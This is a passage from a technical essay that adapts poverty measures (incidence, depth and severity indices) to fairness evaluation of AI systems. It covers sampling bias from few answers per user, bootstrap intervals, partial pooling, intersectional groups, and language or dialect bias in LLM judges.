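| Area under the curve | 0.60 | 0.55 |

All three adjusted indices fall, as Subramanian wants. But the rank weights have a serious side effect, because the best-off group always gets a weight of zero. An increase in that group's failures doesn't change the index until the group becomes worse off than another. With two groups, as in the table, the index equals that of the worse-off group. The rank-weighted index is therefore not subgroup consistent. The root mean square and the area are, but only for the grouping that the evaluator has chosen, and neither is still an average of the group indices.

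When an evaluator treats each group as a single unit, the square root of severity is the root mean square of the groups' depths. In the speech example, it is 0.050 before pruning and 0.055 after. Severity calculated this way responds to inequality between ethnic groups but not within them, whereas severity calculated from individual speakers would respond to inequality between speakers regardless of their ethnicity.

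All three adjustments make the result depend on which groups the evaluator recognizes. Subramanian applied the root mean square to the world's average income shortfall in 1997, calculated from national averages with a poverty line of $3,000 a year. The unadjusted shortfall was 18.6 percent, and adjusting for inequality between seven groups of countries raised it to 24.7 percent. Merging groups never raises the root mean square and usually lowers it, so a developer could improve the reported result by listing fewer groups.

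The adjusted index can also fall when income is taken from the poorest person and given to someone less poor. In another of Subramanian's examples, the line is 10, one group has incomes of 1 and 9, and the other has 1.5 and 2. The second group is poorer by severity. Now the person with 1 loses everything and the person with 2 goes up to 3. Ordinary severity rises from 0.546 to 0.556, but its root mean square over the groups falls from 0.562 to 0.558 because the groups have become more equal. (Subramanian prints half these root-mean-square values, having divided by four people in each group instead of two.) If the person who gains starts at 3.5 instead of 2, the adjusted index also rises. Subramanian regards this flexibility as an advantage, since the index falls after a transfer from a poorer person to a richer one only when their incomes are fairly close, but even that is hard to accept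 in an index of deprivation.

The choice of index also affects who gets help. Subramanian imagines two policymakers, each with a budget of 5 to spend on the same four people. The line is again 10, one group has incomes of 4 and 6, and the other has 3 and 9. A policymaker who minimizes ordinary severity gives 3 to the person with 3 and 2 to the person with 4, which leaves incomes of 6, 6, 6 and 9. A policymaker who minimizes the root mean square over the groups spends more than half of the money on the first group, whose members end with 6.46 each. The poorest person gets only 2.09 and ends with 5.09, well below everyone else, only because they share a group with the person with 9. A developer who used such an index to divide engineering time between users would likewise give less help to a badly served user whose group is otherwise well served. Publishing the ordinary index beside a table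 of group indices shows inequality between groups just as clearly and avoids this result.

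## Estimating the indices from limited data

Suppose a system is right exactly 80 percent of the time for every user, and the line is at 0.80. Nobody falls below the line, so all three indices are zero. An evaluator grades 20 answers per user. By chance, some users get 15 or fewer right answers, so the evaluator counts them as failed. The number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, which gives expected estimates of 37 percent for incidence, 0.044 for depth and 0.0068 for severity, entirely due to sampling error. The true severity index would be 0.0068 if every user had an accuracy of about 73 percent.

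### What more questions do

Let *m* be the number of graded answers per user. For a user exactly at the line, the estimated score is *z* plus a random error with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{z(1-z)}{m}}$$

When *m* is large, the error is roughly normal and is negative about half the time. Any negative error, however small, puts the user below the line, so expected incidence approaches one half. For depth and severity the size of the error matters. Averaging the negative errors, and then their squares, gives

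$$E[\hat P_1] \approx \frac{\sigma}{z\sqrt{2\pi}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{1-z}{z\,m}}, \qquad E[\hat P_2] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2z^2} = \frac{1-z}{2zm}$$

With the line at 0.80, the spurious depth is about 0.20/√*m* and the spurious severity about 0.125/*m*, where *m* is the number of answers per user. The evaluator therefore needs four times as many answers per user to halve the spurious depth, but only twice as many to halve the spurious severity.

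| Answers per user | Incidence (P₀) | Depth (P₁) | Severity (P₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.044 | 0.0068 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.020 | 0.0013 |
| 500 | 0.47 | 0.009 | 0.0003 |

Estimated incidence gets worse as the test gets longer because fewer users score exactly on the line, which counts as a pass. With 20 answers, 22 percent of users score exactly on the line.

In practice, users' true accuracies are not all at the line. If they are spread evenly between 0.60 and 1.00, the true indices are 0.50, 0.0625 and 0.0104. With 20 answers per user, the expected estimates are 0.41, 0.074 and 0.018. Incidence is now too low, depth is about a fifth too high, and severity is about three quarters too high. Noise can bias incidence in either direction, but it can only bias depth and severity upward. The reason is again Jensen's inequality, which implies that random error in each member's score adds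 to the measured shortfall on average, just as averaging over a group's members reduces it.

The errors don't cancel when an evaluator compares groups. Suppose the users in two dialect groups are all exactly at the line, but the first group has 100 graded answers per user and the second has 20. The second group's severity will look about five times as high and its depth more than twice as high, although the system serves both groups equally well. Its incidence will look lower. This is likely to happen because test data are often scarcest for the groups an evaluator is most worried about. Economists have the same problem with household surveys, where Ravallion found that noisier data for some groups can change how the groups rank, and that the change depends on the index.

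One remedy is to randomly sample the same number of answers for every user before comparing groups. This discards data, and it makes the errors equal only if users in the two groups are spread around the line in the same way.

### Correcting the scores

Chesher and Schluter (2001), in *Welfare measurement and measurement error*, worked out approximately how errors in recorded incomes distort poverty indices. The distortion depends on the variance of the errors and the distribution of recorded incomes, but not on the shape of the errors' distribution, so an estimate of the variance is enough to correct the index. That variance is hard to estimate in household surveys but easy to estimate for right-or-wrong answers, because it follows from the binomial distribution.

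For severity, the correction is simple. The square of an estimated gap is too large, on average, by the variance of the score divided by *z*². So for each user with an estimated score *ŷ* below the line, subtract

$$\frac{\hat y(1-\hat y)}{(m-1)\,z^2}$$

from the squared gap, and then average as usual. In the first example this lowers expected severity from 0.0068 to 0.0006, and in the second from 0.018 to 0.011, close to the true 0.0104. Some users near the line will end up with negative values. The evaluator has to keep them, since setting them to zero brings back part of the error.

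No correction can be exact for every possible accuracy. The expected value of anything an evaluator calculates from *m* right-or-wrong answers is a polynomial in the user's true accuracy. The gap is not a polynomial, because it falls in a straight line until the accuracy reaches *z* and is zero from there on.

Depth is harder to correct, but an evaluator can bracket it by splitting each user's answers into two random halves. The evaluator uses the first half to decide whether the user counts as failed and the second to measure the shortfall, which may be negative. A user whose true accuracy is at the line then contributes zero on average, and the expected total is never above the true depth. In the example with evenly spread accuracies, this method gives 0.040, compared with an ordinary estimate of 0.074 and a true depth of 0.0625.

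A more ambitious approach is to estimate the whole distribution of true accuracies, a problem the psychologist Frederic Lord studied in the 1960s for many people who each answered a few test questions. The natural measure of the estimate's error is the area between the true and estimated incidence curves. If that area is *A*, the error in depth is at most *A*/*z* and the error in severity is at most 2*A*/*z*, because both indices come from areas under the incidence curve, but *A* gives no such limit on the error in incidence.

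If an evaluator uses each user's observed share of right answers as that user's accuracy, the area between the estimated and true cumulative distributions shrinks only as 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of questions per user, however many users there are. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, proved that the area can shrink as 1/*m* if there are enough users. Their method chooses a distribution of accuracies whose average, average square, average cube and so on match those estimated from the data. It becomes unreliable when *m* is large compared with the logarithm of the number of users, because the estimates for the high powers are too noisy. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, showed that maximum likelihood, which chooses the distribution that makes the observed counts of right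 answers most probable, does as well on short tests and keeps working on longer ones.

Many different distributions can fit the counts equally well. Two of them might give similar depths but very different incidences, for example if one puts a cluster of users at 0.79 and the other at 0.81, on opposite sides of the threshold. The method also assumes that a user's answers are independent and equally likely to be correct. Questions vary in difficulty, so an evaluator should at least draw them at random for each user.

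Not all errors in the data are random. Pudney and Francavilla (2006), in *Income Mis-Measurement and the Estimation of Poverty Rates*, examined a 2002 survey of 3,600 Albanian households. Households in the lowest tenth by recorded income owned an average of 3.1 of eleven listed durable goods, compared with 2.2 in the next tenth. Many of the households that appeared poorest were therefore not poor, but had incomes recorded as far too low. If these mistakes were unrelated to living standards, the true poverty rate was much lower than the measured one. Without that assumption, Pudney and Francavilla could only give a very wide range for the true rate.

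The equivalent in AI evaluation is a grading script that gives zero to a correct answer because it can't parse the format. A user with a score of zero has a gap of 1 and adds as much to severity as 100 users with gaps of 0.10, so checking the lowest scores by hand is worthwhile. Small systematic errors matter too. According to *Measures of Poverty* (2018), recording consumption 5 percent too low can, in some cases, raise the headcount by 10 percent. A slightly harsh grader could raise incidence in the same way.

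### Sampling users

So far the uncertainty has come from having few answers per user. There is also uncertainty from having only some of the users, and this is much easier to handle. Kakwani (1993), in *Statistical Inference in the Measurement of Poverty*, gave confidence intervals for indices of the FGT kind that make no assumption about how incomes are distributed. Each index is an average of one number per user, so the standard formula for the error of an average applies. The number is the gap to the power α, and its square is the gap to the power 2α. The standard error for a fixed line is therefore

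$$SE(\hat P_\alpha) = \sqrt{\frac{\hat P_{2\alpha} - \hat P_\alpha^2}{n}}$$

The standard error of the estimated incidence is √(*P*₀(1 − *P*₀)/*n*). Calculating it for depth requires the severity index, and calculating it for severity requires the index with α = 4.

In a sample of 500 users with the same mix of scores as model B, a fifth have a gap of 0.05 and another fifth have a gap of 0.45. The estimates, with standard errors in parentheses, are 0.40 (0.022) for incidence, 0.10 (0.0079) for depth and 0.041 (0.0036) for severity. These errors are 5.5, 7.9 and 8.8 percent of the estimates. Kakwani observed the same pattern in poverty data. Severity depends mainly on the few users with the largest gaps, and the evaluator would need about 2.6 times as many users to estimate it with the same percentage error as incidence.

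Lubrano (2016), in *The econometrics of inequality and poverty*, recalls that researchers long thought confidence intervals for poverty measures pointless because the surveys were so large. That argument fails when the sample is split into smaller groups. If two groups have separate samples, the standard error of the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A difference more than 1.96 times this standard error is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. When two versions of a system serve the same users, it is better to calculate the change in each user's contribution to the index and use the standard error of the average change, because differences between users then cancel out.

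A standard error accounts only for the error from sampling users. With 10,000 users who are all exactly at the line and 20 answers from each, the 95 percent interval for severity runs from about 0.0065 to 0.0071, which excludes the true value of zero. Testing more users narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the bias from having few answers per user, so it's often better to spend part of the budget on more answers from each user.

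### The bootstrap

For some figures, such as the square root of severity or the line at which two curves cross, a confidence interval is easier to get from the bootstrap than from a formula. With a sample of 500 users, an evaluator draws 500 at random with replacement, so some users appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator calculates the figure for this new sample and repeats the process about a thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results gives the interval.

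Resampling has to follow the way the data were collected. If each user has many conversations, the evaluator should draw users and take all their conversations, because a user with a strong accent will have many bad transcripts. Suppose 50 users have 20 conversations each, and the scores of a user's conversations have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of an average is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be for independent conversations, so 1,000 conversations carry about as much information as 208 independent ones. Household surveys have a similar structure because interviewers visit clusters of neighbors. Howes and Lanjouw found that accounting for the sample design raised the standard errors of FGT indices by 26 to 33 percent in Pakistan and by 45 to 64 percent in Ghana. In the speech study, Kolluri and colleagues resampled utterances rather than speakers. If speakers recorded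 several utterances each, the p-values are too small.

The bootstrap is also unreliable when a sample contains no failures. If none of 30 users falls below the line, no resample can contain a failure, so the interval for incidence runs from zero to zero. But a system that fails 9.5 percent of its users would produce such a sample one time in twenty.

The line may be an estimate too. In *Poverty Comparisons with Absolute Poverty Lines Estimated from Survey Data*, Simler and Arndt (2006) studied survey data from 8,700 households in Mozambique. Analysts had used the survey to calculate the cost of basic needs, then treated the resulting poverty lines as exact. Simler and Arndt drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of whole clusters and recalculated the lines in each one before calculating poverty. This raised the standard error by 18 percent for national incidence and 27 percent for depth. In Gaza Province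 it rose by more than 60 percent for both indices. In one province it fell slightly for depth, which is possible because errors in the line and the scores can offset each other.

An evaluator who sets the line at human performance should likewise resample the humans each time. With only two people per task, as in *AppSci-Bench*, a resample contains the first person twice, the second person twice, or each person once. The line can therefore take only three values, which is too few for a meaningful interval.

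### Small groups and false disparities

When each group's average is the unit, the same upward bias appears between groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways to summarize how much a model's performance varies across groups, including the difference between the best and worst groups. All six exaggerated the variation in their simulations. For the variance of the group scores, they give the exact amount:

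$$E[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

Here *K* is the number of groups and σₖ is the standard error of group *k*'s score. Suppose a model is 80 percent accurate for each of 100 groups, and each group has 50 people. The true variance between groups is zero, but the expected observed variance is 0.16/50 = 0.0032, or a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points. A breakdown by 40 languages will therefore tend to show more disparity than a breakdown of the same people by 15 age bands, even if the true disparities are equal, because its groups are smaller on average.

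Subtracting the last term of the formula corrects the estimate but not its bootstrap interval. Resampling people within each group adds random error about as large as that already in the original sample. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much in each resample. They tested this by simulating 5,000 people in 100 groups, 1,000 times for each of four scenarios. When performance was truly equal across groups, 95 percent intervals without the double correction never contained the true variance. When performance and group sizes both varied, the intervals contained it 10 percent of the time with no correction, 60 percent with the single correction and 93 percent with the double one.

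They also trained a classifier on the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Without a correction, the share of high earners the classifier found seemed to differ significantly between racial groups and between age groups. With the double correction, both intervals included zero, so the data were too limited to show whether the classifier served the groups equally. Some groups were tiny, and the oldest made up 0.1 percent of the test set.

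For an FGT index, evaluators should resample whole users but not the answers within each user. Resampling the answers as well roughly doubles the spurious severity in the 20-answer example.

### Borrowing from other groups

A group with few data can borrow information from similar groups, which statisticians call partial pooling. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to estimate how often a model answers correctly in each subdomain of a larger domain. The method assumes that the true rates within a domain come from a common beta distribution, and estimates that distribution from all the subdomains. For a subdomain with *C* right answers out of *N*, the pooled estimate is

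$$\hat\theta = \frac{\nu\mu + C}{\nu + N}$$

where μ is the domain's average rate and ν is the number of answers that this average is worth as evidence.

Suppose the average across languages is 0.80 and ν is 40. A language with 12 right answers out of 20 has a raw accuracy of 0.60 and a pooled estimate of (32 + 12)/60, or 0.73. A language with 1,200 right out of 2,000 has the same raw accuracy, but its pooled estimate is 0.604. Pooling is good at removing false alarms, but it also shrinks real gaps. If the system's accuracy for the first language really is 0.60, pooling cuts its gap from 0.25 to 0.083.

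An evaluator can avoid part of this loss by calculating the index across the whole range of plausible accuracies that a pooled model gives for each group, rather than at the center of that range. For the language above, this gives a severity of about 0.012, compared with 0.007 when calculated from the single figure of 0.73.

Poverty researchers use related methods, called small-area estimation, because surveys are too small for local figures. *Poverty Mapping* notes that surveys are often sparse where deprivation is severe, and that a single national Demographic and Health Survey costs $1.5 million to $2 million. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) tested pooling on simulated school assessment data. For Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students, who averaged about two per state, pooling made the interval more likely to contain the true value, but it increased the estimate's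 error when the students whose data it borrowed differed from them.

*DEPART* (2026) applies a hierarchical model to the accuracy of language models across languages and benchmarks, where many combinations of language and benchmark have only a single trial. It separates the general effect of a language from effects specific to one model or benchmark. If accuracy in a language is low across models and benchmarks, results from other benchmarks help estimate accuracy on an untested one, but they don't help if accuracy in that language depends mostly on the benchmark.

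### The intersectionality problem

A system may serve women of color much worse than women or people of color in general. Checking for this requires data on each combination of characteristics, and the groups quickly become very small as characteristics are added. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups for a European audit that combines three yes-or-no attributes with gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, even without age.

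They object to methods that solve the statistical problem by lowering the standard. Kearns and colleagues, for example, multiply each group's disparity by the group's share of the population and require the product to stay below a limit. If the limit is 0.01, a model can be wrong every time for a group with less than 1 percent of the population and still pass. Collecting more data from a badly served group raises its share and can turn a pass into a fail. A limit on an overall FGT index has the same problem, since the index also weights groups by size.

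Himmelreich and colleagues propose setting the same minimum for every group and stating how sure the evaluator is that each group reaches it. They describe two versions. The optimist presumes that the model is good enough until the data show otherwise, and the pessimist presumes the opposite. For a group of *n* people in which the model is right for a share *a*, they use the two ends of an interval:

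$$a \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The optimist certifies any minimum up to the upper end, and the pessimist certifies any minimum up to the lower end. For the whole model, each takes the lowest of its own values across groups as the certificate.

If the model is right for 14 of the 20 people in a group, the interval for its accuracy runs from 0.53 to 0.87. When the required accuracy is 0.80, the optimist, who uses the upper end of the interval, certifies the model even though it was right only 70 percent of the time. The pessimist, who uses the lower end, refuses. If the evaluator tests 2,000 people and the model is again right for 70 percent, the interval narrows to 0.68 to 0.72 and both refuse. The developer of this model is therefore better off under the optimist's rule if fewer people are tested.

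Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this incentive but found little sign of it on 18 standard datasets, where the optimist's value mostly rose as they added data. However, they also trained the models on the added data, which made them more accurate. Buying more test data for a finished system doesn't improve the system, so a company still has an incentive not to buy it.

The pessimist has the opposite problem, usually rejecting a model that should pass. For the group of 20, the lower end of the interval exceeds 0.80 only if the model is right for at least 19 people, which happens just 39 percent of the time when its true accuracy for the group is 90 percent. This mistake seems better when errors are dangerous, because it gives the developer a reason to collect more data. But rejecting the system also does harm when the alternative is no service at all.

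The formula is unreliable for groups this small. If the model is right for everyone in a group, the estimated standard error is zero, so one correct answer from one person would be enough to certify an accuracy of 100 percent. For one dataset, the lowest value is −0.11, from a group with one member, and an accuracy can't be negative. Exact binomial intervals avoid both problems. With them, 19 right answers out of 20 give a lower bound of only 0.78, and the pessimist needs all 20 to be right.

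With thousands of groups, the optimist will also raise many false alarms. If each test errs 5 percent of the time, a model that is just good enough for all 2,592 groups would seem to fail about 130 of them, unless the evaluator requires stronger evidence of failure in each test. The pessimist can limit false certificates without this adjustment, because a false certificate still requires a group below the minimum to pass its own test by luck.

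### Minimum group sizes and missing labels

Evaluators often drop groups below some round number of people. Lum and colleagues object that this can further marginalize already marginalized people, since disparities go undetected in groups that nobody measures. The exact binomial interval offers a better basis for a minimum group size. To show with 95 percent confidence that accuracy is at least 0.80, an evaluator needs at least 14 people even if the model makes no mistakes, because 14 is the smallest n for which 0.8^n is below 0.05. An accuracy of 0.90 takes 29 people, and 0.99 takes 299. The same numbers apply to incidence. Showing that a system fails at most 10 percent of a group takes at least 29 users, even if none falls below the line.

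When a group falls below these sizes, the evaluator can state in the table that there is too little data to tell, and still include the group's members in the overall index, which doesn't require a minimum size for any group.

Sometimes users' group membership isn't recorded. Health researchers in the United States often fill in missing race and ethnicity with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability of each group from a person's surname and address. An evaluator can then calculate a group's index by weighting every user by their probability of belonging to it. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that disparities calculated from these probabilities can be badly biased, and offers ways to estimate how large the bias might be. The probabilities are also least accurate for the two smallest groups, with AUCs of 0.61 and 0.77 (0.5 is no better than guessing),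 compared with above 0.9 for all the others.

Errors of this kind usually make groups look more alike. Suppose a system fails 40 percent of a small group and 10 percent of everyone else. If half of the people the method assigns to the small group belong to the majority, the group's estimated incidence is about 25 percent, more than a third below the true rate.

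## Checking that a shortfall means the same for every group

Collecting more data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if the same score means different things for different groups. Let *h*ₖ(*y*) be how bad it is for a member of group *k* to get a score of *y*. Adding squared gaps across groups measures total harm only if

$$h_k(y) = c\left(\frac{\max(0,\; z-y)}{z}\right)^{2}$$

with the same constant *c* for every group. In other words, equal gaps have to be equal failures. Comparing two versions of a system within one group requires less, because *c* can then differ from group to group. Results for each group can therefore be sound when the total isn't.

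The same shortfall can mean different things for different groups because their data differ, because the test works differently for them, or because the same failure harms one group more than another.

### Groups whose data differ

Even the best possible predictor can be more accurate for one group than for another. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, simulated two groups of about equal size that differ only in their base rate, the share of people who have some condition. The base rate is 50 percent in one group and 10 percent in the other. The predictor uses a single measurement, which in both groups averages 1 among people with the condition and −1 among people without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The table gives new calculations for the best possible predictor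 in this setup, with a risk of 50 percent as the cutoff.

| Predictor | Base rate of the group | Accuracy | Cases found | Healthy people cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't use the group | 50% | 82.0% | 71.8% | 92.3% |
| Doesn't use the group | 10% | 90.2% | 71.8% | 92.3% |
| Uses the group | 50% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Uses the group | 10% | 93.0% | 46.1% | 98.2% |

With the accuracy line at 0.90, the predictor that doesn't use the group meets it for the 10 percent group but has a gap of 0.09 for the 50 percent group. It correctly identifies the same share of cases and the same share of healthy people in both groups. Its accuracy differs only because it classifies healthy people more reliably and the 10 percent group has more of them. Adding the group as an input raises accuracy for both groups, but the 50 percent group still has a gap of 0.07, and no predictor that relies on this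 measurement could eliminate it.

The choice of metric can also change which group fails. If the score is the share of cases found and the line is at 0.80, the predictor that uses group membership passes for the 50 percent group and has a gap of 0.42 for the other group. When a condition is rare, predicting that people don't have it is usually right, so the most accurate predictor misses many cases.

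Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when such differences will appear. Groups may differ in their measurements even though any given measurement implies the same risk in every group (covariate shift), or the same measurement may imply different risks (outcome shift). If the condition causes the measurements, as a disease causes symptoms, the groups may differ in their base rates (label shift, as in the table) or in the symptoms the condition causes (presentation shift). Even the best possible predictor may perform differently across groups in all four cases.

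They propose comparing each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. The evaluator picks a variable *V*, such as the outcome, and weights each person in the test data by the probability that someone with that value of *V* belongs to group *a*. The test statistic is

$$T_a = E[m \mid A = a] - M_a$$

where *m* is the performance metric, *A* is a person's group and *M*ₐ is the weighted average of *m* over everyone. If *T*ₐ is zero, differences in *V* explain the group's result. For the predictor that doesn't use the group, reweighting the population so that 10 percent have the condition gives an accuracy of 90.2 percent, exactly the figure for the 10 percent group. This control fails for the predictor that uses the group, because it finds different shares of cases in the two groups. The evaluator then has to control for predicted risk, since people with the same predicted risk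 have the condition equally often in both groups.

The simulations generally agreed with the theory. Pfohl and colleagues also used census records from California to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year and who has public health insurance. Among the working adults in the data, 50 percent of white people and 20 percent of Hispanic people earned that much. Controlling for characteristics such as age and education explained more of the performance differences for income than for insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group, so people with the same characteristics apparently had different chances of having public coverage depending on their group.

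Pfohl and colleagues warn that *T*ₐ can be zero for a predictor that fits the data badly. A predictor that looks well calibrated for every group in testing may also be wrong in use if a person's chance of appearing in the data depends on both group and outcome.

These controls help to show whether a better model could close a gap, but the gap can harm people either way. Members of the 50 percent group get more wrong predictions, so the index should use their unadjusted scores. The base rate also affects which kind of error is more common. Without the group as an input, 79 percent of the errors in the 50 percent group are missed cases, compared with 29 percent in the 10 percent group, where most errors are false alarms. If missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm, the same shortfall in accuracy is more severe for the 50 percent group, so the evaluator should score the two kinds of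 error separately.

### Questions that change in translation

An educational test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whatever group they belong to. A question that breaks this rule has differential item functioning. For example, a math problem about cricket may be harder for students who have never seen the game than for others who are equally good at math. Testers look for such questions by comparing people of equal ability, because a group's lower pass rate may only mean that the group knows less.

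Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied this idea to translated benchmarks. Their test-takers were about 100 language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The questions came from MGSM, a set of math problems, and Global MMLU, which covers subjects from medicine to the humanities. They used the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between model *i*'s ability θᵢ and question *j*'s difficulty *b*ⱼ:

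$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

For each language, they used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages to put the English and translated versions on one scale. They then tested whether each remaining question had become harder or easier. On average, 48 percent of the math questions and 32 percent of the Global MMLU questions had shifted significantly. In Swahili, the shares were 63 and 69 percent. The average shift changed the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points. This average ignores direction, so the shifts may partly cancel out in a total score.

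The method can't detect a fault that makes every question in a language harder, because the questions that set the scale would get harder too, and the models would look weaker in that language. It may also flag a well-translated question because the models know less about that subject in that language. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating flagged questions or removing them, but removing them without checking could delete failures that the index should count.

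### Labels and automated judges

Wrong answer keys can create a false gap between groups. Suppose a system is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions in two languages, but the answer key is wrong for 2 percent of the questions in one language and 10 percent in the other. If the system's errors and the key's errors are unrelated, measured accuracy is 88.4 percent in the first language and 82 percent in the second. Such errors affect the severity index most because it squares each user's shortfall. With the line at 0.80, key errors that lower a user's score from 0.75 to 0.70 quadruple that user's contribution to the index.

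Labels can also reflect prejudice. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that annotators and classifiers are more likely to call a tweet offensive if it is in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak.

Many evaluators now use language models to grade answers. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight automated judges the same instructions and responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. Four judges were language models that rated responses from 1 to 5, and four were reward models, which developers train to score responses as people would. The language models' mean ratings differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages, with Hindi and Hebrew at the top and several Western European languages near the bottom. With one cutoff for all languages, the share of responses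 that the reward models accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

The usual check on a judge doesn't detect this, because it measures how often the judge prefers the better of two responses in the same language. These judges often did so more than 90 percent of the time. Adding half a point to every score in a language doesn't change any of those preferences, but it can raise failed responses above the line.

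In this study the judges scored more generously in languages with less text online, where language models tend to perform worse, so the bias would hide real failures. But *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which judges gave lower scores to text in such languages. Evaluators therefore have to measure the direction of the bias for the judge they use.

A judge may also rate the worst answers too highly. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares ratings of two models that write Bashkir, a language spoken in Russia. For grammar, automated judges gave the models average ratings of 2.89 and 2.13, while native speakers gave them 2.94 and 1.16. If the line were at 3 and the ratings could be treated as ordinary numbers, the worse model's gap would be 0.29 with the automated judges' ratings and 0.61 with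 the speakers'. Its severity would be more than four times as high with the speakers' ratings.

Judges may also make more random errors in some languages, and random errors raise depth and severity. In KC (2026), *BabelJudge*, a small judge picked a good answer over a deliberately damaged copy 81.5 percent of the time in English and 66 percent in Swahili, though the test used only ten original answers per language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that judges graded the same material inconsistently across languages. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) puts their agreement across 25 languages at about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

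The pattern has exceptions. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), three judges agreed with each other more in Swahili than in English. But judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, so this doesn't show that their grades were right.

Similar problems arise within one language. Mire and colleagues used rules to rewrite 1,843 test items from mainstream American English into African American Language. On the rewritten items, all 17 reward models they tested were worse at picking the response people preferred. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 models. All 17 also gave lower scores to the rewritten responses. However, on texts that people had written in both varieties, nine models gave significantly higher scores to African American Language and six gave significantly lower ones. The lower scores for the rewritten responses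 may therefore be partly due to unnatural rewriting, although the comparison is imperfect because the human-written texts came without prompts.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) comes closer to a test of differential item functioning because it compares writers of similar proficiency. Among English essays in the same official score band, a language model scored those by writers with European first languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than those by writers with East Asian first languages.

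The system under test may also perform worse in a dialect. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that models from four families, including GPT-5.5, still reason less well on problems in African American Language than on the same problems in standard English. If the judge also marks the dialect down, the measured gap combines a real failure with a grading error, and only a separate test of the judge can distinguish the two.

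### Prompts that change the verdict

Measured differences between groups also depend on the prompts. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, by asking it to write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They searched 3,200 responses for stereotype words such as "submissive", "radical" and "quiet", and for several other features. Averaged over all the prompts, the largest difference between the four groups was 6 percentage points, in how often the model used titles such as Mr. and Ms. The difference for stereotype words was 5 points. Vladimirova and colleagues call the reading that the model is fairly even-handed "fragile", because the results vary greatly with the type of prompt.

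The table shows the share of responses with a stereotype word. The last column is a new calculation, with each slice as a unit and a ceiling of 5 percent.

| Type of prompt | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women | Incidence (P₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 25% |
| Story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% | 100% |
| Workplace incident | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 50% |
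| Hiring memo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

An auditor who used only stories would report that the model fails every slice, while one who used only hiring memos would report no failures. The order of the slices also changes, with Christian men having the highest rate for job applicants and Muslim men for the other prompts. Even with the prompts fixed, the highest rate varied from 9.4 to 12.5 percent depending on the random seed. Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card" on which developers would disclose the prompts, settings and scoring rules behind any fairness claim.

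Their word list probably exaggerates the contrast, because some of the matches may not be stereotypes. In a story, "quiet" may describe a street and "traditional" a meal. If so, a match in a story is a different failure from a match in a hiring memo, and adding them up breaks the assumption even within one slice.

An evaluator can rule out many of these problems by keeping the questions and the answer key fixed and changing only what the system is told about the user. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, asked Llama 3.3 70B the same factual questions under 18 stated identities, such as a senior citizen or a person with a PhD. Accuracy differed by up to 3.8 percent. Base rates, translations and labels can't explain the difference, because they were the same for every identity. But this design measures only the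 effect of stating an identity, not differences in what people ask or how they write.

### When the same failure costs more

Suppose a medical chatbot is right 76 percent of the time for each of two groups of users. One group is nurses who check every answer, so when it makes an error they have to send a second query. The other is patients who have no doctor to ask, so an error may lead to a missed diagnosis.

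Poverty economists often account for different needs by giving each group its own poverty line. In a 1986 study of Kenya, Greer and Thorbecke calculated a separate food poverty line for each region because prices and diets varied. They estimated how food spending rose with the number of calories a household consumed, then set each line at the estimated spending for the recommended number of calories. The lines differed in shillings but represented the same nutritional standard.

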